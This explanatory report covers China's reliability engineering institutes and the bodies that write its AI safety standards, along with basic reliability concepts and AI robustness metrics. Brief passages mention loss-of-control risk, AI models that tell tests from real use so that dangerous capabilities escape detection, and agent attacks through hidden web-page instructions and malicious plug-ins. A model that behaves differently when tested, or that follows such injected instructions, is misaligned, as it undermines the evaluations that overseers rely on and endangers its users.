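# Chinese reliability and safety engineering institutions and their role in AI safety

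## What do reliability, safety and security engineers each do?

China has many standards committees, state testing institutes, university departments and industrial safety organisations that between them write technical requirements for products and test whether products meet them. Most are decades older than large AI models, and some now write or run tests for those models. TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, writes most Chinese AI safety standards. CEPREI, an institute in Guangzhou under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), specialises in the reliability of electronic products. How much the older reliability institutes contribute to AI safety is an open question, and answering it requires some engineering terms.

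### Reliability, safety and security

The electronics trade publication I-Connect007 defines reliability as the probability that a product performs its intended function for a specified period under specified operating conditions. The conditions matter because a phone that works for years in an office may fail within a week on an Arctic ship. Safety means avoiding harm to people, property or the environment, and security means protecting against people who intend harm.

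A portable electric heater that has worked every winter for twenty years is very reliable, but it is unsafe if it has no switch to cut the power when it falls over. It could tip onto a rug and start a fire without any part of the heater failing. A heater with a blown fuse is harmless, but it doesn't heat the room. If the owner can turn the heater on by phone and has never changed the factory password, a stranger can turn it on too, which is a security problem. Worn contacts break at random, while an attacker looks for the weakest point and tries another when the first is closed.

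LIMSWiki's *Reliability engineering* explains that reliability and safety engineers share many methods of analysis, but reliability engineers concentrate on what failure costs in downtime, spare parts, repairs and warranty claims.

### One Chinese word for safety and security

Chinese uses a single word, *anquan* (安全), for both safety and security, so translators have to choose. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University translated it as "safety" in the title of TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Feedback)* (2023), although TC260's own English title uses "security". CSET's translator preferred "safety" because the draft mainly covers accidents and unforeseen problems, not deliberate abuse. When translating a 2019 white paper by CESI, the MIIT institute that runs TC260's secretariat, CSET's translator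 used "security" wherever there was doubt. The title of the final national standard contains *anquan* twice, and CSET translated it first as "security", in "Cybersecurity Technology", and then as "safety", in "Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence".

Names of organisations also change in translation. China's self-described counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes is called the China AI Safety and Development Association in English, but its Chinese name literally translates as "China AI Development and Safety Research Network" (Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, 2025).

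Foreign readers disagree about how much to infer from the word *anquan*. In December 2024, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Huawei and other Chinese companies signed a pledge on AI *anquan*. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) treats the pledge as a case of imagined convergence with Western concerns. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, cited in the same article, argues that the term has begun to include international concerns such as existential risk. The hazards a document lists are a better guide to its meaning than the word alone. The 2023 draft from TC260 lists more than 30, including algorithmic bias, leaked personal information and copyright infringement. It also has rules for answering questions about China's political system. An engineer would call much of what the draft covers under "safety" content control.

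### Failure rates

Engineers first measured reliability in aviation. Shortly after the First World War, they compared aeroplanes with one, two and four engines by counting accidents per hour of flight, according to *A brief history of reliability* (Høyland and Rausand, 1994). Unreliable electronics then made the subject urgent. I-Connect007 reports that vacuum tubes, the glass components in wartime radios and radar sets, needed replacing five times as often as all other equipment.

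The basic quantity is the failure rate, λ (lambda), which is the number of failures per hour of operation among units that still work. If λ is constant, two formulas follow.

- Probability that a unit survives for time t: R(t) = e^(−λt)
- Mean time between failures: MTBF = 1/λ

Suppose a laboratory runs 1,000 power supplies for 1,000 hours each and five fail. That is about a million hours of operation, so λ is 5 ÷ 1,000,000, or 0.000005 per hour, and the MTBF is 200,000 hours, nearly 23 years. The chance that one supply runs for a year (8,760 hours) without failing is e^(−0.0438), about 96 percent.

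Under the same formula, only 37 percent of the supplies would still work after 200,000 hours, so it is a mistake to read an MTBF as a lifetime. The laboratory observed none of them for longer than six weeks, and the calculation assumes a constant λ, which real products have only in the middle of their lives. New units fail more often because of manufacturing defects, and old ones because they wear out. To catch early failures, manufacturers "burn in" components by running them hot and under voltage before sale and discarding those that break.

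If a machine needs all of its 100 parts to work, and each part has a 99 percent chance of surviving a mission, the machine's own chance is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37 percent. *Reliability is a new science* (2026) recounts how this kind of link between component and system exposed the limits of ordinary quality control for complex military equipment. In 1957, an advisory group to the US Department of Defense published the AGREE report, which helped turn reliability into a discipline with its own standards. The same paper adds that the discipline's assumptions often proved inadequate once systems contained advanced electronics and software. *Reliability science experiments* states that statistics of failure times work only where somebody has observed failures, which makes them a poor tool for a truly new product.

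### Looking for failures in advance

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) helps engineers find possible failures before a product has a track record. The engineers list every component, write down each way it can fail, and trace the effect on the whole product. In a heater, for example, the thermostat's contacts might weld together, and the heating element would then never switch off. Many teams score each entry from 1 to 10 for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, multiply the three scores, and work first on the entries with the highest results. The list has to include other kinds of failure besides breakage. *Current status and prospects of reliability systems engineering in China* (Wang, 2021) names malfunction, degradation, discontinuity and "unexpected functionality" as ways in which a function can fail.

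A fault tree works the other way, from one bad outcome, such as a fire, down to the combinations of events that could cause it. An AND gate joins events that must all happen, and an OR gate joins events when any one is enough. If the thermostat sticks in one heater out of 1,000 each year, and the backup cut-out fails to act one time in 100, that combination should cause a fire in one heater out of 100,000 each year. But multiplying the rates this way is valid only if the two faults are independent. If one power surge can ruin both parts, the true rate is far higher. FMEA can miss this too, since it usually examines parts one at a time. Wang treats failures that spread through interfaces between parts as a separate class, "coupled failures", which engineers have to identify at the level of the whole system.

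### Functional safety and its integrity levels

The heater's cut-out acts only when something else has gone wrong. Functional safety is the part of overall safety that depends on protective functions like this one working correctly, usually through electronic controls. In a chemical plant, the equivalent might be a sensor, a small computer and a valve that together stop the flow when pressure gets too high.

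The international standard IEC 61508 grades safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL), from 1 to 4. It uses one scale for functions that act once a year or less, and another for functions that act more often or all the time.

| Level | Probability of dangerous failure each time the function has to act | Probability of dangerous failure per hour, for frequent or continuous use |
|---|---|---|
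| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁸ |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁹ |

Engineers Ireland's *Safety integrity levels* also expresses the same figures as risk reduction. A SIL 3 function that acts on demand cuts the risk by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000.

A SIL 4 function in continuous use may fail dangerously at most about once in 100 million hours, or more than 11,000 years, so nobody can confirm the rate by running one device and waiting. Besides a calculated failure probability, IEC 61508 therefore requires a disciplined process of design, verification and failure analysis. This matters most for software, because software does not wear out and its faults are design mistakes. Developers must also build in a minimum of redundancy. The sensor manufacturer Pepperl+Fuchs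 describes the common "M out of N" arrangement, in which a system has N independent channels and any M of them are enough to carry out the safety function.

### The safety case

A safety case is a structured, documented argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a given setting. It is needed because test results and fault trees do not by themselves show that a product is safe enough. For the heater, the top claim might be that it will not start a fire in normal household use. Narrower claims would support this, such as "the heater switches off within two seconds of falling over", each with its own test report. The safety case would also list assumptions, for example that nobody dries clothes on the heater. British regulators require operators of nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms to produce safety cases.

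A regulator using a checklist decides in advance what counts as safe, and the company shows that it complied. A safety case instead requires the company to argue that its system is safe, and a critic can challenge any step of that argument. Engineers use the wider term "assurance" for all the evidence and argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

### Frontier risk

Frontier risk is the risk of severe harm from the most capable AI models. Its two main forms are catastrophic misuse, such as using a model to help build a biological weapon, and loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. Both matter more with AI agents, which plan tasks and carry them out using tools. Agents run programs, browse websites and send messages, so their mistakes take effect outside the chat window.

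The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) sorts risks in a way that engineers would recognise. It separates misuse from malfunctions, and lists both "reliability challenges" and loss of control under malfunctions. "Malfunction" is an awkward word for loss of control, because a system that competently pursues the wrong goal may have every part working, as with the heater on the rug. The report's expert advisory panel had nominees from more than 30 countries and organisations, including China.

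A second difficulty concerns testing. A capacitor behaves the same way on a test bench as in a radio under the same load, and failure-rate calculations rely on that. Bengio and colleagues report that AI models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous capability could go undetected before release.

### How reliability engineering began in China

In China the discipline grew out of military electronics. According to Wu and Qian's *The Start and Growth of China's Semiconductor Industry Technology (1949—1978)* (2021), the country's telecommunications factories made mostly military equipment in the early 1950s, and the government moved the whole electronics industry into the defence sector in 1953. Radar sets, field radios and missiles needed stable, dependable parts. Early integrated circuits were less stable than single transistors, and Wu and Qian count the military focus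 among the reasons China adopted integrated circuits late. Quality suffered badly after 1964, when the government began to move key factories to remote, often mountainous regions, away from their suppliers.

CEPREI did China's first reliability work in the 1950s, according to *Development of Reliability Engineering in China* (2006). The institute's profile on the recruitment site Jobui gives its founding year as 1955. The methods spread from electronics to machinery, and from hardware to software.

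The United Nations brought foreign expertise to CEPREI. In 1983 the UN consultant Abe Okun taught a three-week seminar there on testing and certifying electronic components. Okun's *Qualification and Surveillance Laboratory for Consumer Electronic Products* records 42 regular students, 24 from CEPREI and most of the others from provincial testing stations, factories and the electronics ministry. The institute had sent 19 questions in advance, including one on how Americans evaluate the failure rates of components. Okun brought US military specifications and handbooks under a State Department licence. *Testing of large-scale integrated circuits* (Brown, 1989) reports on a visit by a second UN expert, who taught there in January 1989.

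Civilian industries took up the methods at about the same time. *On the Management of RMS of the Large Complicated Systems* (Yao and Gu, 1999) reports that the power industry introduced them in the 1970s and opened a national reliability centre in 1985. China's 300-megawatt thermal generating units were available 81 percent of the time in 1991 and 87 percent in 1997. Yao and Gu credit reliability management, but the number of these units more than tripled over the period, and newer machines may explain part of the gain. They also point to 13 successful Long March rocket launches in a row, and they urged the government to apply military experience to large civilian systems.

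The field's academic centre is Beihang University, an aerospace university in Beijing. Yang Weimin, an expert in defence technology, founded a department of systems engineering and a reliability research institute there in 1985, according to Beihang University's *School of Reliability and Systems Engineering*. Yang's main idea was "reliability systems engineering", which *Framework of theory and technique about reliability system engineering* dates to 1991. Yang compared it to medicine, in that engineers should prevent, diagnose and treat failures throughout a product's life. Wang, who has worked in the field for more than 30 years and writes as an advocate of it, notes that a definition entered the Chinese Military Encyclopedia in 2007. The armed forces have also set much of the field's basic vocabulary. The PLA General Armament Department's *Reliability, maintainability and supportability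 terms* (2005) replaced a 1990 military standard.

Chinese engineers in this tradition speak of "six characteristics" that a good product needs beyond its performance. Wang lists them as reliability, safety, maintainability, testability, supportability and environmental adaptability. Safety is separate from reliability, and protection from attackers is not on the list.

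## Who writes China's AI safety standards, and how binding are they?

TC260 works mainly on protection from attackers, which the reliability engineers' list leaves out. By April 2026 it had published more than 400 national standards on cybersecurity and data security and was preparing over 80 more, according to SESEC's *SAC/TC260 First Standards Week of 2026* (2026). SESEC, a project partly funded by the European Commission, tracks Chinese standards for European industry. TC260 started working on AI recently, and other committees write AI standards too.

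### Regulators and their committees

The State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR) is at the top of China's standards system. Its standards arm, the Standardization Administration of China, publishes national standards and sets up the national committees that draft them. Much of SAMR's AI work is coordination. Xinhua's *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI* (2026) reports that SAMR brought together 15 technical standards bodies to develop 49 of the 78 standards, on applications such as smart cities and intelligent manufacturing. SAMR, together with companies and research institutions, led the other 29, which cover general subjects such as data governance.

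Each industry's regulator does much of the remaining work on standards. A table of duties from the Shanghai Administration for Market Regulation, *上海市人工智能标准体系建设任务保障措施分工表*, cites the principle that whoever manages an industry must also manage its standards. In Shanghai, the market regulator coordinates the work and publishes the results. The industry regulators work out which standards they need, draft them and make sure companies use them. The national system divides the work in a similar way.

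The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is the lead regulator for online services, including generative AI. One of its deputy directors, Wang Jingtao, chairs TC260. The CAC also guided TC260's work on the third version of the AI Safety Governance Framework, a catalogue of AI risks and countermeasures. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) names the CAC's own data and technology centre among the bodies that drafted the framework. The CAC therefore helps write the standards it later uses to judge companies.

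A CAC official chairs the committee, while CESI, an institute of a different ministry, handles its day-to-day work. CSET identifies CESI as MIIT's Fourth Electronics Research Institute, which makes it a sister institute of CEPREI, MIIT's Fifth.

### Where the remits compete

In December 2024 MIIT set up its own AI standards committee. It has 41 members, including managers from Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei, according to TechNode's *China’s Ministry of Industry and Information Technology establishes AI Standardization Technical Committee* (2024). Its secretariat is at CAICT, the MIIT think tank that tests AI models. The founding plan, MIIT's *工业和信息化部人工智能标准化技术委员会筹建方案*, assigns the committee general AI subjects such as terminology, datasets and large models, as well as risk prevention, safety governance, data security and information security. The last two are TC260's core subjects.

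In March 2025, MIIT's committee released a draft plan to complete standards on the security of data, algorithms, models and applications within two to three years. *AI Safety in China #19* (2025), from Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise that works on AI safety, points out that these are industry standards, which rank below TC260's national ones.

The overlap is clearest for AI agents. In March 2026 MIIT asked for comments on 121 planned industry standards. One of them, named in a headline listed by National Business Daily's *全国网络安全标准化技术委员会发布《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》* (2026), covers the security of applications that use the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting AI models to outside tools. A week later TC260's members met to discuss two agent security projects in the AI working group and one in the data security group on how agents process data. Proposers compete even within TC260.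 The data security group's agenda had two proposals with the same title, on labelling network data, one marked "SG Hubei" and the other "CERT".

The ministries limit the rivalry by issuing some documents together. HSF Kramer, a law firm, lists the CAC, the planning agency and the Standardization Administration as co-issuers of MIIT's 2024 guide to AI standards. According to CSET's translation of the guide, *Guidelines for the Construction of a Comprehensive Standardization System*, it governs standards for both AI technology and its uses in industry. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in China* reports that the CAC, the planning agency and MIIT also issued joint guidelines on agents on 8 May 2026. The two sides also draw on the same institutes. CAICT, for example, houses the secretariat of MIIT's committee, and a CAICT director is a vice-chair of TC260's AI group.

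Some AI standards come from outside both committees' usual fields. MIIT announced in June 2026 that a mandatory standard for automated driving was ready for approval, with a proposed start date of 1 July 2027. Xinhua's *事关自动驾驶系统安全 相关国标进一步征求意见* (2026) reports that the draft covers inspection of a "safety file" as well as confirmatory tests.

Official totals give little idea of how much of this work concerns safety. MIIT vice minister Xin Guobin said in August 2026 that China had formulated nearly 200 "key" AI standards (闫, *China has formulated nearly 200 key standards for AI sector*, 2026). The Standardization Administration counted more than 40 national AI standards issued since the start of 2025. TMTPost's *2025年至今中国已经研制发布40余项人工智能国家标准* gives as examples a performance test for AI servers, a series on developing and evaluating large models, and a scale for grading how intelligent a device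 is, which is meant to expose products falsely presented as intelligent.

### Which documents are mandatory

Under China's Standardization Law, industry and local standards are normally recommended, so a mandatory technical rule usually has to be a national standard. For AI, companies encounter at least six kinds of document.

| Document | Who issues it | Formal force | Example in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
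| National standard, GB | National standards authorities | Mandatory | GB 45438-2025, on labelling AI-generated content |
| National standard, GB/T | National standards authorities | Recommended | GB/T 45654-2025, on the basic safety of generative AI services |
| National guidance document, GB/Z | National standards authorities | Guidance | Six documents on AI in particular sectors, in draft in July 2026 |
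| Industry standard | A ministry, such as MIIT | Recommended | Security of the Model Context Protocol, proposed in March 2026 |
| TC260 technical document | TC260 | None as a national standard | TC260-003, the 2024 forerunner of GB/T 45654 |
| TC260 practice guide | TC260's secretariat | Advice | TC260-PG-202515A, on emergency response for generative AI services |

Practice guides are the quickest of these to produce because the secretariat publishes them itself. Their stated purpose is to publicise standards and give practical guidance on them. TC260's *网络安全标准实践指南* (2026), a draft on the safe use of AI in any industry, distinguishes between the two main kinds of standard by telling organisations to "satisfy" (满足) the mandatory standard on labels but only to "refer to" (参考) the recommended standard on generative AI services.

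### From proposal to published standard

A standard starts as a project proposal, sometimes from a regulator. The CAC proposed the mandatory standard for agents, with China Mobile leading the drafting. A working group discusses successive drafts, and its members vote on whether the text is ready for public comment. After the comments, the drafters prepare an approval draft. MIIT put its approval draft on automated driving out for one more week of comments. The national authorities then approve the text and publish it under a GB number.

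A mandatory standard can take more than a year to approve. TC260's AI group discussed one for human-like AI services, such as companion chatbots, at its first meeting in spring 2026. The group's leaders expected approval in April 2027.

GB/T 45654 has been through the whole process, starting as the 2023 draft that CSET translated. In February 2024 TC260 issued the finished text as a technical document, and developers began to use it for the safety assessments that regulators required. In May 2024 the committee released a first draft of a national standard on the same subject, and the final version came out in 2025. By then, companies had been using the technical document for about a year.

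The first draft of the national standard was more authoritative than the technical document it was due to replace, but narrower. In the technical document, TC260 advised companies to watch for long-term risks, including deception, self-replication and misuse in biological or chemical weapons. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI noted in a 2024 talk that the draft did not specify these risks (Ng, in *AI Policy in China*). TC260's earlier advice had included no concrete tests, so a company could follow it in name only.

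TC260 has also turned practice guides into standards. In August 2023 it published a guide on labelling AI-generated content, and by 2025 there was a mandatory standard on the subject, GB 45438. In March 2026 the secretariat released a draft guide on home security cameras, and within weeks the committee was discussing a national standard based on it. A practice guide can therefore give companies early notice of a rule, though many guides never lead to one.

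### How recommended standards become binding in practice

A recommended document gets most of its force from the requirement to file with the regulator. Binding CAC regulations require developers to register their generative AI services and carry out a safety self-assessment. Ng explained that the assessment requirements largely followed TC260's technical document, which had no legal force of its own. A developer who ignored it would have had to find another way to satisfy the regulator. Ng added that regulators could use the same process for frontier risk, for example by asking developers to assess whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, which would not require a new law.

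The reach of this mechanism depends on what has to be filed. GB/T 45654 defines a generative AI service as one that provides text, images or other content to the public. A model that a laboratory uses only for its own research does not fit that definition, however capable it is. This is a large gap for frontier risk, because an uncontrollable system could do harm before anyone offers it to the public.

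Advisory documents also shape inspection. TC260 offers its draft guide on AI applications as a reference for regulators and outside testing organisations, and one of the guide's basic principles is that test results should give regulators a basis for supervision. The planned cybersecurity labelling scheme for home cameras goes further. Its tests are based on the secretariat's practice guide on cameras, so a manufacturer that wants the label has to follow that advisory guide.

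Procurement is a third route, though mostly still a plan. Under the same draft guide on AI applications, organisations should place each application in one of five risk levels, from "low" to "especially major", and rate the safety maturity of every company that builds, deploys or runs it. A company whose rating is below the application's risk level has to improve or be replaced. A hospital that followed this advice would be choosing its suppliers by a recommended standard, and a supplier that wanted the contract would have little choice but to comply. The kinds of organisation that would apply the guide helped to draft it, including two of China's largest banks, data centres under the education and emergency management ministries, and the health commission's statistics centre. In spring 2026, the standards for rating risk and maturity were still drafts open for comment.

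The CAC wants formally binding rules for some products. It published draft regulations on human-like AI services in December 2025 and issued the final version in April 2026, while TC260 worked on the mandatory standard. The agent standard has met more resistance. SESEC reports objections that the definition of an agent is unclear, that the technology is immature, and that premature binding rules could hold back innovation. An unclear definition is a serious problem for a mandatory standard because companies need to know whether it applies to them. A recommended standard backed by a filing requirement avoids part of this problem because the regulator can settle doubtful cases one at a time, but it gives companies less certainty about what the regulator will accept.

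### The AI working group, WG9

Until 2026, TC260 handled AI safety mainly in a special group on emerging technologies, which also dealt with quantum computing. On 20 March 2026, TC260 announced a separate AI group, WG9. According to Digital Policy Alert's *China* (2026), the group's tasks are to study existing AI safety standards, propose a system of standards and write new ones. Companies, universities and research institutes can join if they are registered in China as legal persons and work in the field.

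Foreign companies can meet this condition through their Chinese subsidiaries. When TC260 formally launched WG9 in Zhuhai at the end of March, its 89 member organisations included the Chinese arms of Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Siemens, Dell and Fujifilm Business Innovation. Membership lets them see drafts early and argue over the wording.

Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* gives the group's leaders.

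| Role | Name | Home institution | Institution's field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chair | Zhou Bowen | Shanghai AI Laboratory | AI research |
| Vice-chair | Zhang Zhen | CNCERT, the national cybersecurity emergency response team | Response to cyberattacks |
| Vice-chair | Wei Kai | CAICT | Telecommunications and AI policy, model testing |
| Vice-chair | Sheng Xiaobao | Third Research Institute of the Ministry of Public Security | Police technology |
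| Vice-chair | Hou Yuanwei | China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center | Security evaluation |

Wei directs CAICT's AI research institute, according to China Daily (2025), so two of the five leaders come from organisations or departments devoted to AI and the other three from security bodies. None comes from CEPREI, Beihang University or any other classical reliability institute.

CEPREI helped draft the January 2026 guide on AI applications, a much smaller role than setting WG9's agenda. TC260 lists it as one of the guide's 22 drafting organisations, along with CESI, Huawei and Alibaba Cloud. CEPREI may also be a member of WG9, since SESEC names only a few of the group's 89 members, all of them foreign companies.

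Professional background may affect which failures a group looks for. In March 2026 CNCERT warned the public about OpenClaw, an AI agent that had spread quickly in China. CNCERT listed the risks as hidden instructions on web pages, malicious plug-ins, known software vulnerabilities and mistakes about what the user wants. Only such mistakes can cause harm without an attacker, and a reliability engineer would probably have listed them first.

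### What WG9 is working on

At the group's first meeting, on 31 March, Zhou called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance" and wanted to explore ways for countries to recognise each other's test results. The agenda was more practical, covering eight proposed projects for 2026, five standards already under development and two translations into foreign languages. Subjects included code-generating AI, government use of large models, training text, services used by minors and the detection of AI-generated content.

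On 4 April TC260 published its priorities for the year:

- grading AI applications by risk
- assessing organisations' AI safety maturity
- human-like AI services
- AI agents
- safety guardrails
- data security and personal information in AI

More than 350 representatives of over 200 organisations attended WG9's second plenary meeting, in Shanghai on 12 and 13 May, and discussed 16 proposed national standards, according to Trivium China's *China holds major AI safety standards meeting* (2026).

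The third meeting took place on 18 July at Shanghai AI Laboratory. Members discussed the mandatory agent standard again and voted on releasing six guidance documents for public comment. These cover AI in broadcasting, education, finance, health, emergency management and government, according to the news report *重磅！六大领域 AI 安全标准即将公开征求意见* (每日新闻摘录, 2026). Most of the group's output in its first months therefore dealt with specific uses of AI, although the agent standard applies across industries and covers human intervention and emergency shutdown.

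### The AI Safety Standards System

WG9 also inherited the *AI Safety Standards System (V1.0)*, a draft plan that TC260 released in January 2025. It lists 24 existing and future standards for putting the first version of TC260's governance framework into practice. Concordia AI found planned standards on loss of control, safety alignment, risk assessment and agent safety, as well as ordinary cybersecurity subjects. One was a guide to building "guardrails" against loss of control, though it was unclear whether anyone had started work on it.

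More than a year later, guardrails were among TC260's priorities, but no project on WG9's first agenda had guardrails or loss of control in its title. The map showed standards the committee hoped to write, not necessarily ones it had drafted.

TC260 does not appear to have revised its standards system, the plan for turning its governance framework into standards, although it has updated the framework twice since drawing up the plan. It published the second version of the framework in September 2025 without changing the standards system to match, and Concordia AI expected a revision to be among WG9's first tasks. In July 2026 WG9 was still reviewing progress on the system. The third version of the framework followed in September 2026, and Xinhua's announcement of it does not mention a new standards system.

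### The November 2026 announcement

On 3 November 2026 the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, promised to speed up work on a "foundational, comprehensive" AI law. Wang Ruomeng, a deputy head of its innovation and high-technology department, also promised safety standards and ethical rules covering the whole life cycle of AI, and faster legislation on data, computing power, algorithms and important applications. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) noted that China still had no national law devoted to AI.

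According to Sina Finance's *国家发改委：人工智能安全挑战需要各国共同面对* (2026), Wang also called for countries to develop safety standards together and warn each other of vulnerabilities, citing several AI safety incidents around the world that year.

The government had promised most of this before. It first announced plans for a national AI law in 2023. The five-year plan of March 2026 already called for a "full life-cycle risk management system", according to The Star's *China’s five-year plan emphasises ‘orderly’ AI development amid global tech volatility* (2026). In May the State Council, China's cabinet, included faster work on a comprehensive law in its agenda for the year, MLex's *China State Council puts AI, cybersecurity legislation on 2026 agenda* (2026) reports. The planning agency itself made a similar promise on 31 July, according to TMTPost's *发改委：将加快人工智能法的立法进程*. The repetition suggests steady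 political support, but Wang gave no date for a draft.

Life-cycle standards could also build on TC260's January 2026 draft guide, which divides the life of an AI application into seven stages, from planning to retirement, and gives safety advice for each. A law could give such standards a firmer legal basis. A 2025 amendment to the Cybersecurity Law requires the state to strengthen AI risk prevention and security supervision, but The Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* notes that it sets no detailed duties for companies. For now, those duties come from the CAC's regulations on particular services and from the standards that companies use to comply with them.

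## What do China's reliability institutes and university departments do on AI?

CEPREI, CESI and Beihang University all belong to MIIT. Their engineers use AI to predict when equipment will fail, and some of them also assess whether AI systems are themselves reliable. Only the second activity has much to do with AI safety. For example, a neural network might predict that a pump's bearing will fail next month, but to assess the network itself, engineers would need to measure something like how often it overlooks worn bearings. Papers on either activity may have both "artificial intelligence" and "reliability" in their titles, so a keyword search can make the field look more involved in AI safety than it is.

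### Using AI to predict failures

The government encourages engineers to use AI as a tool. A 2023 national policy, *制造业可靠性提升实施意见* (opinions on improving the reliability of manufacturing), acknowledges that Chinese products are still much less reliable than the best foreign ones. It calls for digital and intelligent technology, better testing and better training to help close the gap.

Much of the research is about learning more from expensive tests. Costly products often yield only a handful of failures in the laboratory, and a careless analysis of so few cases can be badly wrong. Cai, Sheng and colleagues, in *Artificial Intelligence Enhanced Reliability Assessment Methodology With Small Samples*, combined a search algorithm with a Bayesian neural network, which attaches probabilities to its answers. They used AI to assess the reliability of ordinary products, rather than assessing the reliability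 of AI.

Engineers at Beihang have applied neural networks to the power supplies used in chip life tests, in which chip makers run a chip hot, sometimes for 1,000 hours or more, to check how long it will last. Liu, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Model Selection and Optimization for Fault Diagnosis in Two-Stage Switching Power Supplies*, explain that even a tiny ripple in the supply voltage can spoil such a test or destroy the chip. They looked for a model that could quickly locate faults in the power supply. Huang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Research on Degradation Prediction Technology of Secondary Switching Power Supply*, used another network to predict how the power supply ages.

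The space industry takes part in this research too. *Intelligence model-driven multi-stress adaptive reliability enhancement testing technology* is by Huang, He and colleagues at a national reliability laboratory, Beihang University and the China Aerospace Science and Technology Corporation, a state company that builds rockets and missiles. They used AI to plan tests that put a product under several stresses at once, so that engineers destroy fewer specimens. All of this research may produce better hardware, but it doesn't show whether a chatbot or a self-driving car is safe.

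### What the institutes test, and for whom

CEPREI routinely works on electronic products. Its certification company checks household appliances, audio and video equipment, computers and telecommunications terminals under China's compulsory certification scheme. EMSD, the Hong Kong department that regulates electrical safety, also lists CEPREI's laboratory among the bodies that may certify electrical products. On AI, CEPREI contributed to TC260's guide on AI applications. Some of its engineers also belong to an MIIT key laboratory for the quality of intelligent manufacturing equipment, and in 2026 they published a method for assessing the risks of large models. CEPREI's ties to defence date from the 1950s.

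CESI dates from 1963. According to a profile published by UNIDO, the UN's industrial development agency, it began by developing individual standards and later added testing, inspection and metrology (the science of measurement). Its certification company covers information technology equipment and electric bicycle batteries and chargers.

CESI has more influence on AI through TC260's secretariat than through this product work. It also reports on China's AI standards as a whole. The opening slides of its *National AI Standardization Work Report* (2025) describe "reflection on excessive regulation" abroad and a European shift towards innovation and competitiveness.

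Laboratories have had a national standard for testing large models since February 2025. *Artificial intelligence—Large-scale model—Part 2* (2025), numbered GB/T 45288.2, has two groups of measures, one for how well a model understands its input and one for how well it generates output. Both groups measure capability, and high scores on them don't amount to a safety assessment because the model could still give a user dangerous help.

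A third MIIT body, the China Software Testing Center (中国软件评测中心), is known for its work on ordinary software but also tests AI. It opened in 1990 and has more than 600 staff. It describes itself as the country's first independent organisation for quality testing in both the civilian and the defence sectors, and its clients include the defence industry. Its software testing laboratory offers tests of AI chips and algorithms and hosts an MIIT key laboratory for evaluating intelligent systems. The laboratory's customers include State Grid, China Mobile, Tencent and Baidu. Its service list gives little indication of how strict the tests are.

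### Beihang's reliability school

Beihang University's School of Reliability and Systems Engineering is large for such a specialised field. The university reports that the school has 108 full-time academic staff, 216 undergraduates and 519 postgraduates. It has completed more than 500 research projects since the late 1990s and led the creation of the State Key Laboratory of Reliability and Environmental Engineering Technology.

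Beihang University's *Introduction of School of Reliability and Systems Engineering Department* lists degrees in aircraft quality, safety engineering and control science, and an alliance of more than 60 universities and companies for teaching reliability. It does not mention AI, but individual teams at the school do work on it. One team advertised three master's places for 2025 in "intelligent software reliability", according to Beihang University's *Enrolment Information* (2025).

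Computer scientists at Beihang also test AI, so crediting all of the university's AI testing to its reliability school would overstate what reliability engineering has done. The DIG laboratory, in the School of Computer Science and Engineering, set out to build a platform for evaluating AI algorithms and finding their hidden defects. It chose image classification, speech recognition and sentiment detection in text for its demonstrations.

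The school's engineers have been more ambitious in standards. Beihang is listed first among the 17 organisations that drafted *Technical requirements for reliability of complex intelligent systems* (2025), a standard from the Chinese Institute of Command and Control (CICC), a learned society. CICC's documents are association standards, which are voluntary unless a contract or regulator requires them.

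Six of the other drafters are state institutes in shipbuilding, weapons, military electronics and aviation, which shows how close this work is to defence. The rest include the State Key Laboratory, the China Electric Power Research Institute, an airline maintenance company and the University of Warwick in Britain. CEPREI and CESI are not among the drafters.

### Measuring the reliability of an AI system

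The CICC standard is Chinese reliability engineers' most complete attempt to apply their methods to AI. It defines a reliable AI system as one that keeps working acceptably not only when a component fails but also when its input data change or someone deliberately interferes with it. It classifies the data, the model and the computing platform as separate sources of failure.

Some of the measures, including mean time between failures, come directly from hardware reliability. The standard adds a version that counts only failures caused by the model. Suppose a camera system on a ship runs for 1,000 hours and fails five times, three times because of overheating and twice because the network misclassified a buoy as a boat. The mean time between failures is 200 hours for the system and 500 hours for the model. For software that acts only on request, the standard uses the probability of failure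 on demand, which is the number of failed requests divided by the total number of requests.

Robustness needs new measures. Testers disturb the input, for example with fog or with an "adversarial" pattern, a small change that an attacker has calculated to mislead the network. They then compare several results:

- accuracy on undisturbed inputs
- accuracy under each disturbance, and the average across all of them
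- the drop from undisturbed accuracy to that average
- the share of inputs that the model gets right under every disturbance

For example, a network might correctly classify 95 of 100 images when nothing disturbs them, 90 in fog, 80 with blur and 70 with an adversarial pattern. Its average accuracy under disturbance is 80 percent, a drop of 15 points. But if the three disturbances cause errors on different images, the network gets only 40 of the 100 right every time. Counting the images it always classifies correctly can therefore reveal a weakness that the average doesn't show.

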